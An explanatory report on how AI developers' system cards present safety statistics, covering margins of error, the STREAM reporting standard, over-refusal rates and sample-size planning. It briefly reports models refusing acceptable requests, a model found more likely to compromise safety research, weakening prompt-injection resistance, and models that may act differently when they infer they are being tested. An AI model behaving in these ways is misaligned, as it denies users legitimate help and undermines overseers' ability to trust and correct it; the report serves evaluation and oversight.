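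Google applies absolute standards internally. It says the three summer models "satisfied required launch thresholds" for child safety but gives neither the thresholds nor the scores.

### Gemini 4 Argon

In October 2026, Google published a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, its most capable model. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi sums up the card's safety, tone and refusal scores as "number is better". He welcomes the report's length but complains that he often had no way to tell what its scores meant.

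He also objects to the choice of baselines. In his reading, Google compares Argon sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that Argon always comes out ahead, most clearly on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Readers could make the missing comparison themselves if Google had published a rate for each model. Google may have had other reasons for the choice, such as which older models it had already tested.

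At least one of Argon's results is reported as an absolute rate. In Google's tests, prompt injections succeeded against the model 0.7% of the time, according to Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*, an Italian news report. An absolute rate is more informative than a percentage change, but readers also need the number of attempts to judge its uncertainty. One successful injection in 143 attempts would give a 95% interval of about 0.1% to 3.9%, while 100 in 14,300 would give 0.6% to 0.9%.

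### xAI's response rates

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, reports a rate for each model. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the main refusal measure is the response rate, the share of harmful queries that the model is willing to answer, with separate figures for the API and the website. Lower is better, the reverse of Anthropic's harmless response rate. xAI used the same refusal test again for xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), which should make those two models easier to compare than models with different tests. The test covers only serious crimes that xAI's policy prohibits, so a low response rate reveals little about the milder violations behind Google's 2025 figures. For xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), xAI ran its tests with a single agent unless it stated otherwise. Customers can also run Grok 4.20 as several agents working together, and the single-agent rates may not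 hold there.

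## Outside reviews of system cards and the STREAM reporting standard

Outside reviewers of system cards complain that developers leave out margins of error, don't explain what their results mean, and play down results that got worse. Most of this criticism concerns tests of dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, because developers use those tests to decide which safeguards a model gets. In August 2025 a group of researchers published STREAM, a reporting standard that is meant to fix many of these problems and includes a rule on uncertainty.

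### Scores without a threshold

In spring 2025 OpenAI tested its reasoning model o3 on four sets of biology questions. The model came close to the top of the scale on one and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI concluded that o3 was near its high-risk threshold for biological weapons but had not crossed it, and didn't state what score would have led it to conclude otherwise. Google DeepMind cleared Gemini 2.5 Pro after publishing its scores on six multiple-choice tests, without human scores for comparison. Anthropic gave thresholds for many of its tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 but mostly didn't explain what crossing one would mean. It wrote only that Opus 4 generally did better at hacking one group of three simulated networks than an older model, which had already succeeded on two of them.

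A margin of error doesn't show which scores are dangerous. If a model scores 55% on a biology test with a margin of four points, its true score is probably between 51% and 59%, but a reader still doesn't know whether the danger starts at 50% or at 80%. Readers have the same problem with safety rates when a developer keeps its thresholds private, as Google does for child safety.

Anthropic was more open about Claude Opus 4.5. It had decided in advance that if a model scored below certain benchmark thresholds, it would rule out that the model could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.5 had roughly reached those thresholds, so it also relied on a survey of 18 employees who used the model heavily. None of them believed that the model could do the job. Readers can see that Anthropic settled the question by judgement because the benchmarks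 no longer could.

Later cards have drawn the same complaint. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), thezvi agrees with Anthropic that Claude Mythos 5.2 stays below its next biology threshold, but asks "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". In one of Anthropic's exercises, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished the task within 16 hours without the model. From these counts, readers can calculate a 95% interval of about 57% to 93%, which is probably too narrow because people who worked in teams don't give independent answers. But nobody outside Anthropic knows whether either end of that range would have been a cause for concern.

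How a developer runs a test can affect the score more than chance does. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability. It later allowed the model several attempts per task, which raised the score to about 0.72. On some of the tasks in RE-Bench, another test of AI research, Anthropic measured 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6, while METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had measured 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6. The two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 differed by ten times as much as Anthropic's scores for the two models. These cases are not typical, but a confidence interval would not have revealed the problem in either.

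### Results that got worse

Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises a review by the Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS), part of the Norwegian research institute. The review covers the system card that Anthropic published in June 2026 for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model but have different safeguards. CAISS compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, and judged how much of the content outsiders could check, but didn't test the models.

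CAISS concluded that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results because the results depend on Anthropic's internal tools, large computing budgets or settings that customers can't select. It found similar limits at OpenAI and Google. It credited Anthropic with giving more information than either company about how its models compare with competitors' and about test questions that had leaked into the training data, but found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about these leaks.

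CAISS's most serious charge is that Anthropic understated the ways in which the new models were less safe. The UK AI Security Institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older models to compromise safety research. The models and their safeguards had also become worse at blocking prompt injections, and the handling of self-harm had declined. Anthropic disclosed all of this in the card, but CAISS argues that it reported the declines quietly "beneath a reassuring headline", and calls this the clearest sign that Anthropic presented the model as better than the evidence shows.

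The figures in Simula's summary don't show how certain the declines are, which partly determines whether a headline is too reassuring. A sevenfold increase, like OpenAI's honesty ratios for Astra, means little without the counts. For example, a rise from 1 failure in 100 runs to 7 in 100 (invented numbers) wouldn't quite rule out equal underlying rates. The decline on self-harm needs the same check because Anthropic's margins of error on that subject have often been about 10 points or more, and some differences from earlier cards may come from revised tests.

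A decline can belong in a summary even if it isn't statistically certain. A developer that puts its gains in the headline and its declines further down gives most readers too favourable a picture, even if every number is correct. CAISS found comparable declines in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 documentation and treats them as an industry-wide pattern. OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.5 was on par with its predecessor, despite lower scores in most comparisons, fits that pattern.

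### Error bars that cover 68%

In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Ian Arawjo, who teaches computer science at the Université de Montréal, shows a chart in which GPT-5.5 looks like the clear winner because its error bar doesn't overlap those of its competitors. The bars extend one standard error either side of each score, so they capture the true value only about 68% of the time, though people read them as nearly certain. When Arawjo redraws the chart with 95% intervals, the bars overlap.

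Whether error bars show one standard error or a 95% interval changes what it means when they touch. Suppose two models have equal standard errors and their one-standard-error bars just touch. The scores are then two standard errors apart. The standard error of the difference is √2 times that of either score, so the gap is only 1.41 times the standard error of the difference, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about 16% of the time. If 95% intervals just touch, chance would produce a gap at least that large only about 0.6% of the time, as Arawjo also points out. For a difference to be significant at the usual 5% level, one-standard-error bars need clear space between them, while 95% intervals can overlap by almost 30% of their length.

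Unlabelled error bars are worse, since a reader can't convert them. Someone who mistakes a standard error for a 95% margin will call a difference significant whenever it exceeds one standard error of the difference. If the models are equal, that happens 32% of the time instead of 5%.

Arawjo found that Scale AI, a company that runs public model rankings, labels its margins only as a "range". Anthropic described the error bars in one set of benchmark results as coming from "bootstrap sampling within problems". A bootstrap redraws the observed results at random many times to measure how much the average varies. Arawjo objects that readers can't tell from this description whether the bars are standard errors or intervals. If Anthropic resampled only within problems, every redraw contains the same problems, so the bars also leave out the uncertainty from the choice of problems.

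He had found 95% intervals used as error bars only in METR's chart of the length of task that models can complete. This reflects where he looked, mostly at charts of capability scores that developers had recently shared. Some of Anthropic's safety margins are 95% margins, whether or not they are labelled as such, so his objection applies more clearly to capability charts than to the safety tables in system cards.

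He also argues that any bar with sharp ends encourages readers to treat values as either inside or outside it. He proposes "smudge plots", in which the 95% interval is solid and the colour fades to 20% opacity at the ends of the 99% interval and 2% at the ends of the 99.9% interval. These plots would help with charts, but a label and the number of prompts would help more with a printed rate.

Arawjo cites a review of 445 papers on AI benchmarks, of which only 16% used any statistical tests. Developers often run benchmarks from such papers, so a company that copies a paper's method will usually copy one without an uncertainty estimate.

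### The STREAM standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer should report about a test of a model's chemical or biological abilities. STREAM stands for A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports. The team includes people from METR, the research group GovAI and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and it revised its drafts after comments from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

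STREAM has 28 criteria. Reviewers give a developer one point for fully meeting a criterion, half a point for meeting its stated minimum, and nothing otherwise. Only information in the developer's own report counts, so a detail that appears only in the paper that introduced the test earns no credit. Five of the criteria directly address problems that make safety rates hard to interpret.

| Subject | Minimum, for half a point | Also needed for a full point |
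|---|---|---|
| Size of the test | The number of distinct questions the model answered | If the developer used only some of the questions, the size of the full test and how it chose them |
| Automated grader | Whether the developer checked the grader against people or another grader | A measure of how often they agreed, or the reason for not checking |
| Model version | Which versions the developer tested and whether they match the released one | If it tested only other versions, an estimate of how their abilities differ |
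| Uncertainty | A measure such as a standard error, or a confidence interval with its level (95%, for example) | The number of runs, with the uncertainty given in text, a table or a clearly labelled chart |
| Human comparison | Summary scores for the people who took the test | The uncertainty of those scores, the reason for the choice of summary, and any differences between the human and AI tests |

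A standard error is enough to satisfy the rule on uncertainty, so a chart of the type Arawjo criticises would pass if it were clearly labelled. This is defensible because a reader can convert a labelled standard error into a 95% margin. An undefined ± is harder to score because a reviewer can't tell what it represents. It fails if it is a confidence interval, since the developer hasn't given the level, but it arguably meets the minimum if it is a standard error.

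McCaslin and colleagues justify the rule partly by the need to tell whether a difference between two scores is noise. But they ask for the uncertainty of each score, not of the difference, so readers can compare the scores only roughly.

The sample answer also shows how a developer could fully meet the rule and still leave out much of the uncertainty. It describes an imaginary model with a mean score of 47.3% over 10 complete runs and a 95% interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. In a related example, the standard deviation is 8.2 points. Dividing 8.2 by √10 and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 5.1 points, close to the interval's half-width of 5.2. The interval therefore appears to measure only how much the score changes when the developer repeats the same test.

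The choice of questions can add more uncertainty than variation between runs. Suppose a model always answers a given question the same way and gets 47% of a 48-question test right. Ten runs would give identical scores and an interval of zero width. But if the 47% were used to estimate the model's score on similar questions, the margin would be about 14 points. The zero-width interval is right for a claim about those 48 questions, such as whether the score passed a threshold set for that test, but not for a claim about biological knowledge in general. STREAM separately asks for the number of questions, so a careful reader could notice when an interval leaves out this uncertainty.

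McCaslin and colleagues limit the standard to reporting quality, so a developer could get full marks for a badly designed test if it disclosed enough for readers to see the flaws.

### Three reports from spring 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM standard to three reports published before it existed. They chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time, so the results probably overstate how well the industry reports its evaluations. All three reviewers had helped to write the standard. For most tests, two of them scored each criterion separately, and then all three met to settle disagreements. Only one reviewer made the initial assessment for Gemini.

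They found large differences between tests in the same report as well as between companies.

| Report | Released | Criteria at least partly met, for a single test | Virology test: labelled confidence intervals | Virology test: human expert scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | 16 April 2025 | 11 of 20 on laboratory protocols; 8 of 22 on long-form biology questions | No | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | At most 11 of 23 | No | Yes |
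| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 June 2025 | At most 5 of 19 | Yes | No |

The denominators differ because some criteria don't apply to some tests. Together, the three reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria on at least one test, and fully met eight. No company met the other seven on any test. These included giving a sample question, describing in full how the developer got the best performance from the model, and stating what evidence would have led to a different conclusion about risk. The last gap supports the complaint about missing thresholds.

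All three companies ran versions of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about problems in laboratory work. Only Google gave labelled confidence intervals for its score, although its report met the fewest criteria overall. OpenAI and Anthropic also gave human scores, but Google didn't, so readers of its report had little basis for judging whether its score was high.

When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of its six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. The virology comparison isn't exact because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

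The o3 results show why readers need more than an interval. On a version of the virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later tested them on its recommended version, in which the model must identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. Better models may no longer score higher on the easier version. Intervals around the two 59% scores would not have shown this, and might have made the apparent tie more convincing.

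Reed and colleagues sent each company its draft assessment and considered any objections before settling the scores. They accept that reasonable reviewers could still disagree with some scores. They also warn that three reports from a few months of 2025 may not represent current practice, and their impression is that reporting has become more detailed over time. The September 2026 jailbreak table for GPT-6 Astra, which includes labelled 95% intervals, is evidence of this for uncertainty reporting.

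### Applying the rule to refusals and honesty

STREAM doesn't cover refusal rates, harmless response rates or honesty rates. McCaslin and colleagues expect that others could extend it fairly easily to dangerous abilities in fields such as cybersecurity, but they don't list safety behaviour among the possible extensions.

STREAM's uncertainty rule would still be useful for these safety metrics, but most of the tables in system cards would score badly on it. OpenAI's main safety tables and Google's percentage changes would get no points because they have no margins of error. OpenAI's labelled jailbreak intervals would meet the minimum but would not get full credit without the number of runs. Anthropic's harmless response rates for Claude Opus 5 would be hard to score because their ± is undefined.

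The rule would need some changes, however. In a typical biology benchmark, a developer asks a limited set of questions many times, so the number of runs is important. In a refusal test, a developer sends thousands of prompts and may collect only one or two responses to each, so the number of distinct prompts matters more, along with the number of responses per prompt and whether some prompts are translations of others. The rule would also have to require a type of interval that works near 0% and 100%, and an interval on the difference between models.

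In STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues recommend reporting the highest score from any run as well as the mean, because a single dangerous answer can matter. This advice also suits refusal tests, where the counterpart would be the share of prompts that produced a harmful response at least once in, say, 10 attempts. If 1% of a model's responses are harmful, they might come from the same 1% of prompts every time, or from nearly 10% of prompts once each. The average is the same, but a persistent attacker would have a much easier time in the second case.

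Secrecy is a weak reason for leaving out details such as prompt counts and confidence levels, because they wouldn't help anyone misuse a model. STREAM lets developers withhold sensitive material if an independent body confirms that it has seen the material.

### Claude Opus 4.5's over-refusals

A LessWrong reviewer called Claude Opus 4.5's over-refusal rate of 0.23% importantly worse but quoted only the percentages, although Anthropic had printed a ± value beside each one. That value was 0.02 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.03 for Opus 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, refused 0.10% of the requests.

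| Opus 4.5 compared with | Rise in over-refusals | 95% range if the ± is a 95% margin | 95% range if the ± is a standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 0.10 points | 0.06 to 0.14 | 0.02 to 0.18 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.13 points | 0.09 to 0.17 | 0.05 to 0.21 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.18 points | 0.14 to 0.22 | 0.11 to 0.25 |

None of the ranges includes zero, so the reviewer was right that the rate had gone up. Only the comparison with Opus 4.1 is close. If the ± is a standard error, rounding in the published figures could bring the lower end of that range to about zero.

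Another part of the same card suggests that the ± is a 95% margin. Anthropic ran simulated conversations based on 93 test cases in 10 areas of risk, repeating each case 10 times, which makes about 93 conversations per area. If those conversations were independent, the 95% margins for failure rates of 22%, 13%, 5%, 4% and 3% would round to 8, 7, 4, 4 and 3 points, which are the margins Anthropic printed. The over-refusal figures fit this calculation less neatly. Without extended reasoning, Haiku 4.5 has a lower rate than Opus 4.5 (0.12% compared with 0.18%) but a wider margin (0.05 points compared with 0.03), so Anthropic may have used different numbers of responses or another method.

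The main remaining doubt is whether the printed margins account for related prompts. Anthropic translated the same prompts into six languages and ran them with extended reasoning on and off, so each original prompt can account for 12 responses. If the margins ignore this and the correlation between responses to the same prompt is above about 0.4, the rise over Opus 4.1 is no longer clearly larger than chance. The rise over Sonnet 4.5 would still be clearly larger than chance even if all 12 responses always agreed. Opus 4.5 also refused more often than each of the three older models in every language, but the six results aren't independent because the prompts are translations of one another.

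The repeated conversations have the same problem, which weakens one of Anthropic's claims. Opus 4.5 failed in 5% of conversations about deadly weapons and Opus 4.1 failed in 22%, which Anthropic calls a statistically significant improvement. It is significant if all the conversations are independent, since the 17-point gap would have a margin of error of about 9.5 points. But each area has only about nine test cases, and if runs of the same case have a correlation of 0.5, the margin would be about 22 points. Comparing the models case by case might recover some of that precision. Opus 4.5 also did better than Opus 4.1 in nine of the 10 areas, so an overall improvement is likely even if the weapons result is uncertain.

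Anthropic also draws a conclusion about over-refusals that its margins don't fully support. Opus 4.5 refused more often with extended reasoning (0.27%) than without it (0.18%), which Anthropic describes as a reversal of the trend for all other recent models. If the ± values are 95% margins, the difference for Opus 4.5 is probably real. But of the three older models in the table, only Opus 4.1 clearly refused less often with extended reasoning (0.08%) than without it (0.17%). The gap is 0.04 percentage points for Haiku 4.5, with a margin of about 0.05, and 0.01 points for Sonnet 4.5.

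Anthropic called the rise over Opus 4.1 a "minor uptick", so it agreed with the reviewer that the rate had risen but disagreed about how much this matters, which an interval cannot determine. The rise is about 10 more wrong refusals in every 10,000 acceptable requests on sensitive subjects. Between the same two models, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful response fell from 0.86% to 0.22%, or 64 fewer in every 10,000. Most users would probably accept that tradeoff. However, Anthropic found that the extra refusals with extended reasoning came mainly from questions about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking, so people who work in those fields would encounter them more often than the average suggests.

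## The proposal to add error bars, and its limits

In November 2024 Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, which publishes system cards, argued for adding error bars to the results of language-model tests. Miller argued that these tests are experiments and that developers should analyse them as other sciences do, instead of simply putting the highest score in bold.

He illustrated the argument with two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought, and invented scores on three real tests of mathematics and coding.

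| Test | Questions | Galleon | Dreadnought | Difference in points | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 65.5% | 63.0% | +2.5 | +1.2 to +3.8 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 83.6% | 86.7% | −3.1 | −7.2 to +1.0 |
| MGSM | 2,500 (250 in ten languages) | 75.3% | 78.0% | −2.7 | −6.1 to +0.7 |

Galleon's lead on MATH is the only difference larger than chance would easily produce, although most readers would call Dreadnought the better model because it wins the other two tests by wider margins.

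In *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a post summarising the paper, Anthropic recommended reporting differences, standard errors, intervals and correlations for any comparison of two models. Anthropic's own tables of harmless response rates give only a ± for each model's rate.

### The standard error of a rate

Under Miller's assumption that the prompts are a random sample from a larger population, a test score estimates the model's average over that population, with a standard error of

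SE = √(Var(s)/n)

where s is the score on one prompt, Var(s) is the variance of those scores and n is the number of prompts. When every score is 0 or 1, this becomes the familiar √(p(1 − p)/n). The general version also covers graders that give partial marks, such as the one OpenAI uses for cybersecurity requests. In a safety table, it supplies the margin beside each rate.

The standard error needs a correction when the prompts include groups of related ones, such as translations of one request. For each pair of prompts in the same group, the developer multiplies the amounts by which their scores differ from the average. The developer then sums these products, counting each pair twice, divides by n², and adds the result to SE². If translations tend to fail together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

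The size of the correction is hard to predict. Miller applied it to Anthropic models on two reading tests that ask several questions about each passage. On one, with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On the other, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51. A developer who reports the number of distinct requests alongside the number of prompts at least shows readers how large such a correction could be.

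### The standard error of a difference

For two models that answered the same prompts, the standard error of the difference is

SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

where SE_A and SE_B are the two models' standard errors and r is the correlation between their scores, prompt by prompt. Squaring it gives the variance of the difference. If the models answered different prompts, r is zero and the last term disappears. According to Anthropic, r is between 0.3 and 0.7 for frontier models on popular tests. Those are mostly tests of ability, and nobody can assume that refusal tests behave the same way.

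If the developer published the single number r, outsiders could use this formula to calculate the precise margin from the printed rates, without the prompt-by-prompt results.

In simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, for example, Claude Opus 5 scored 8 points above Claude Opus 4.8. If each ± is a 95% margin and the correlation r is zero, the margin for the difference is 13.5 points. If the models faced the same scenarios and r was above about 0.65, the margin would be under 8 points, and the improvement would be statistically significant. Multi-turn conversations are probably too variable for a correlation that high, but only Anthropic can check.

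### How many prompts a test needs

Miller also gives a formula for planning a test, based on the smallest difference that the developer wants to be able to detect:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here n is the number of independent prompts and δ is the difference to detect. The constant z₁ is 1.96 if the developer accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when the models are equal. The constant z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of a significant result when the true difference is δ. The middle part measures noise, where ω² is the variance across prompts of the gap between the two models' average scores on each prompt. The terms σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much each model's answers to the same prompt vary, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers collected per prompt.

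With one answer per prompt and separate prompts for each model, the middle part reduces to p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B), where p_A and p_B are the two models' rates. Suppose a developer wants to detect a fall in the harmless response rate from 99.0% to 98.5%. The middle part is then 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.985 × 0.015, or about 0.0247. Multiplying by 2.8² and dividing by 0.005² gives about 7,700 prompts per model.

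Using the same prompts for both models lowers this number, because shared failures cancel out. If r is 0.5, the test needs about 3,950 prompts. On average, the older model would then fail about 40 of them and the newer one about 59, and 24 or 25 of those failures would be shared. The comparison would depend on roughly 15 prompts that only the older model failed and 35 that only the newer one failed. The test needs about 5,500 prompts if r is 0.3 and about 2,400 if r is 0.7.

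The required number of prompts rises again when prompts are related. If each request appeared in seven languages and scores on translations of the same request had a correlation of 0.5, a comparison on separate prompts would need about 31,000 prompts (4,400 distinct requests).

Detecting an improvement takes fewer prompts than detecting an equal decline. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that detecting a fall in harmful responses from 1% to 0.5% takes 4,670 prompts per model. That many prompts would give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement but only about a 59% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 1.5%, because measured rates of harmful responses vary less as they approach zero. A developer who uses only enough prompts to detect an improvement is therefore more likely to miss a decline of the same size.

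Many public tests are far smaller. Kaur calculated the power of eight of them to detect the same halving of a 1% harm rate, and none reached 80%. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, had about a 23% chance of detecting it. These figures are rough because the harm rate is an assumption and the eight tests measure different things.

The formula also works backwards, from a published margin to the difference the test could reliably detect. Multiplying the 95% margin for a difference by 1.43 (2.8 divided by 1.96) gives the change the test had an 80% chance of detecting. For the self-harm conversations above, that is about 19 points if the samples are separate, so the test would more often than not have missed a real decline of 10 points.

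### Several answers to the same prompt

Collecting several answers to each prompt reduces only the noise from the model's randomness, so the gain depends on how much the answers to the same prompt vary. Suppose that 1% of a model's responses are harmful. If the same 1% of prompts fail every time, more answers don't improve precision. If instead 10% of prompts each fail one time in ten, collecting ten answers to each of 1,000 prompts cuts the standard error from 0.31 percentage points to 0.13, which is as precise as about 5,500 prompts answered once. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

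A developer could also remove the randomness by setting the temperature to zero, so that the model nearly always gives its most likely answer. Miller advises against this unless the purpose is to study the model at that setting, because it can bias the score. In the example where 10% of prompts get a harmful response one time in ten, the most likely answer to every prompt is probably harmless. The model could score 100% at zero temperature even though its users got harmful responses 1% of the time.

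### Small tests and near-perfect scores

Miller's intervals rely on the Central Limit Theorem, by which the average of many independent scores approximately follows a bell curve. It is less clear how many scores are enough. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the intervals by simulation. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0% and 100%, simulated 200 tests of each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate.

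With 100 questions, the standard 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and they did so even less often on smaller tests. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%. On a real 20-question test of how well models use tools, the standard method produced intervals that extended past 100% or had zero width.

The 2.5-point shortfall is an average over success rates from 0% to 100%. Safety rates are mostly near 100%, where the method is much worse. Suppose a model's true harmless response rate is 99%. In a test of 100 prompts, there is a 37% chance of seeing no failures, in which case the interval has zero width and misses the true rate. Overall, the "95%" interval contains the true rate only about 63% of the time, compared with about 92% for the Wilson interval.

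With 1,000 prompts, the standard interval's coverage recovers to about 93%, but the interval makes the model look safer than it is about 6.6% of the time and less safe than it is under 1% of the time.

For safety rates, the number of failures is a better guide than the number of prompts to whether the interval stays within the possible values. By Bowyer and colleagues' condition, the interval extends past those values when a test has three failures or fewer, however many prompts the developer used, so three failures in 10,000 prompts cause the same problem as three in 100.

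This also helps to interpret Anthropic's undefined ± values. In August 2025 the company reported Claude Opus 4's over-refusal rate as 0.05% (± 0.07%). A standard error can't be larger than its failure rate, because the two are equal with a single failure and the standard error is smaller with more. So the ± must be a wider margin, presumably 95%, and the rate probably reflects the equivalent of about two refusals. The same argument applies to Claude Fable 5's child-safety over-refusal rate of 0.12% (± 0.15%), published with the results for Claude Opus 5. The other undefined ± values in that card are therefore probably 95% margins too.

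Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval for a single rate. The Bayesian method starts by treating every true rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then updates on the results. After S successes in N trials, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S), and the interval covers its middle 95%. Either method takes a few lines of code.

The Bayesian method can also give the probability that one model is worse than another, which readers may find more useful than "not significant". In the earlier example, the fall from 95% to 93% on 200 prompts per model wasn't statistically significant, but the probability that the newer model is really worse is about 79%. That figure depends on the starting assumption. In the simulations, intervals based on that assumption generally did no worse than the standard ones, even when the true rates were mostly high or mostly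 low.

Accurate error bars are even harder to calculate for small tests with related prompts. In the simulations, neither the simple interval nor Miller's correction for related questions gave the right coverage, and only a Bayesian model of the groups of prompts did. Anthropic's simulated conversations for Claude Opus 4.5 are such a test, with only about nine cases in each area of risk.

Bowyer and colleagues accept that the standard method works when a test has thousands of examples, but say it is hard to know in advance how many a particular test needs. They add that the alternatives are about as easy to use and perform no worse on large tests. Miller's formulas for planning and comparing tests remain useful, but the simple interval is a poor choice for a rate of 99.9%.

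### What an interval leaves out

Even a perfectly calculated interval covers only sampling error. According to Kaur, a safety test needs a large enough sample, but it must also establish that the prompts represent the conditions in which people will use the model and that good behaviour carries over to requests worded differently. A reader who sees 98.8% (± 0.1%) may reasonably take the 0.1 for the whole uncertainty, so a precise-looking margin could do more harm than giving no margin.

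When a grader makes systematic errors, a larger test can make the confidence interval less likely to contain the true rate. Suppose a model's true harmless response rate is 99.0%, but the grader wrongly flags 0.2% of the harmless responses. With 1,000 prompts, the 95% interval usually contains the true rate, but with 50,000 prompts it does so only about 2% of the time.

Scores from different testers show how much the test set-up can matter. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, combined published results from many sources and found that GPT-5's scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. Sampling error would give the lower score a margin of only about 3 points. In 181 cases, several organisations had reported a score for the same model on the same measure, and in 94 of these the scores differed by more than 5%.

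Unrepresentative prompts are harder to measure. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another public set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real messages from chatbot users. On a measure of similarity in wording, prompts within the test sets scored 0.18 against one another and 0.06 against the real messages. Real attackers may write prompts much more like those in the test sets, so this difference doesn't show that the tests are bad. But if a kind of request is rare in a test and common in use, a model could handle it badly and still pass with a very narrow interval.

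Comparisons have the same weakness. Kaur cites Chouldechova and colleagues, who concluded that tests of resistance to attack rarely meet the conditions for a valid comparison between systems. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* cites the same work in saying that scores from different conditions or subsets of prompts can't be compared fairly. A developer can still calculate an interval for the difference between two such scores, but it won't show which model is safer.

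Test awareness makes the formulas invalid, because they assume that each new prompt adds some information. Kaur points out that if a model infers that it is being tested and follows a single policy throughout, all the evidence depends on that one decision. The entire test then amounts to one group of related prompts.

### What a partial interval can still rule out

Kaur nevertheless denies that safety tests are close to worthless. If a model gives no harmful responses to the 520 prompts in AdvBench, its failure rate on such prompts is unlikely to be as high as 1%, because a model that unsafe would get a clean result only 0.5% of the time. The result can't rule out a rate of 0.1%, which would produce a clean result 59% of the time. The developer can therefore claim an upper bound of about 0.57% on the failure rate for prompts of this kind, if the prompts are roughly independent and the grader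 is accurate.

Kaur also finds that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single observed failure. With 520 prompts and possible harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean result favours the lower rate by about 14 to 1. One failure also favours the lower rate, since a model with the higher rate would be expected to fail about five times, but only by about 7 to 1. When the possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result is nearly uninformative, and a single failure is the stronger evidence.

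Intervals based on sampling error do leave out other sources of error, but the risk of false precision is a weak reason not to report the intervals. A bare 98.8% looks at least as precise as 98.8% (± 0.1%). The other sources of error usually add to the uncertainty, so a gap within the sampling margin is weak evidence of a real difference, however good the grader. Anthropic's Opus 4.1 card puts Opus 4's over-refusal rate in bold, but sampling error alone makes that emphasis unjustified. A gap outside the margin still needs to be checked for grader bias or for mistakes like the one behind OpenAI's HealthBench correction.

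The objection is strongest for the largest tests. Anthropic's August 2025 revision of its standard test moved Opus 4's score by more than twice the sampling margin. For rates with margins of a tenth of a point or less, sampling error is probably one of the smaller uncertainties, and readers would learn more from an estimate of how often the grader is wrong than from a narrower margin. For tests with a few hundred prompts or fewer, sampling error alone is often large enough to justify error bars.

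### What reporting rules ask for

Several proposals besides STREAM include rules on uncertainty. Under an author checklist reproduced in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026), a machine-learning paper, researchers should state what source of variation their error bars capture, how they calculated the bars and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error. They may use bars of one standard error if they label them. They should also avoid symmetric bars that include impossible values, such as negative error rates. Fable 5's child-safety margin is symmetric and includes impossible values, so it would break this rule.

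*SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a set of reporting rules for software-engineering tools built on language models, recommends that researchers report two quantities that developers often confuse. The standard deviation measures how much results vary from one run to the next, and the confidence interval, 95% by default, measures how precisely researchers have estimated the average. For a safety rate, a developer could report how often the same prompt gets different outcomes, alongside the confidence interval for the overall rate.

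*Evaluation Cards* is more ambitious but does less about sampling error. Anka Reuel, who also criticised the GPT-6 Astra card, and her colleagues built a platform that collects published scores for 5,816 models and flags missing or conflicting information. It checks whether results include the settings needed to reproduce them, such as temperature and maximum answer length, and 96.5% lack at least one.

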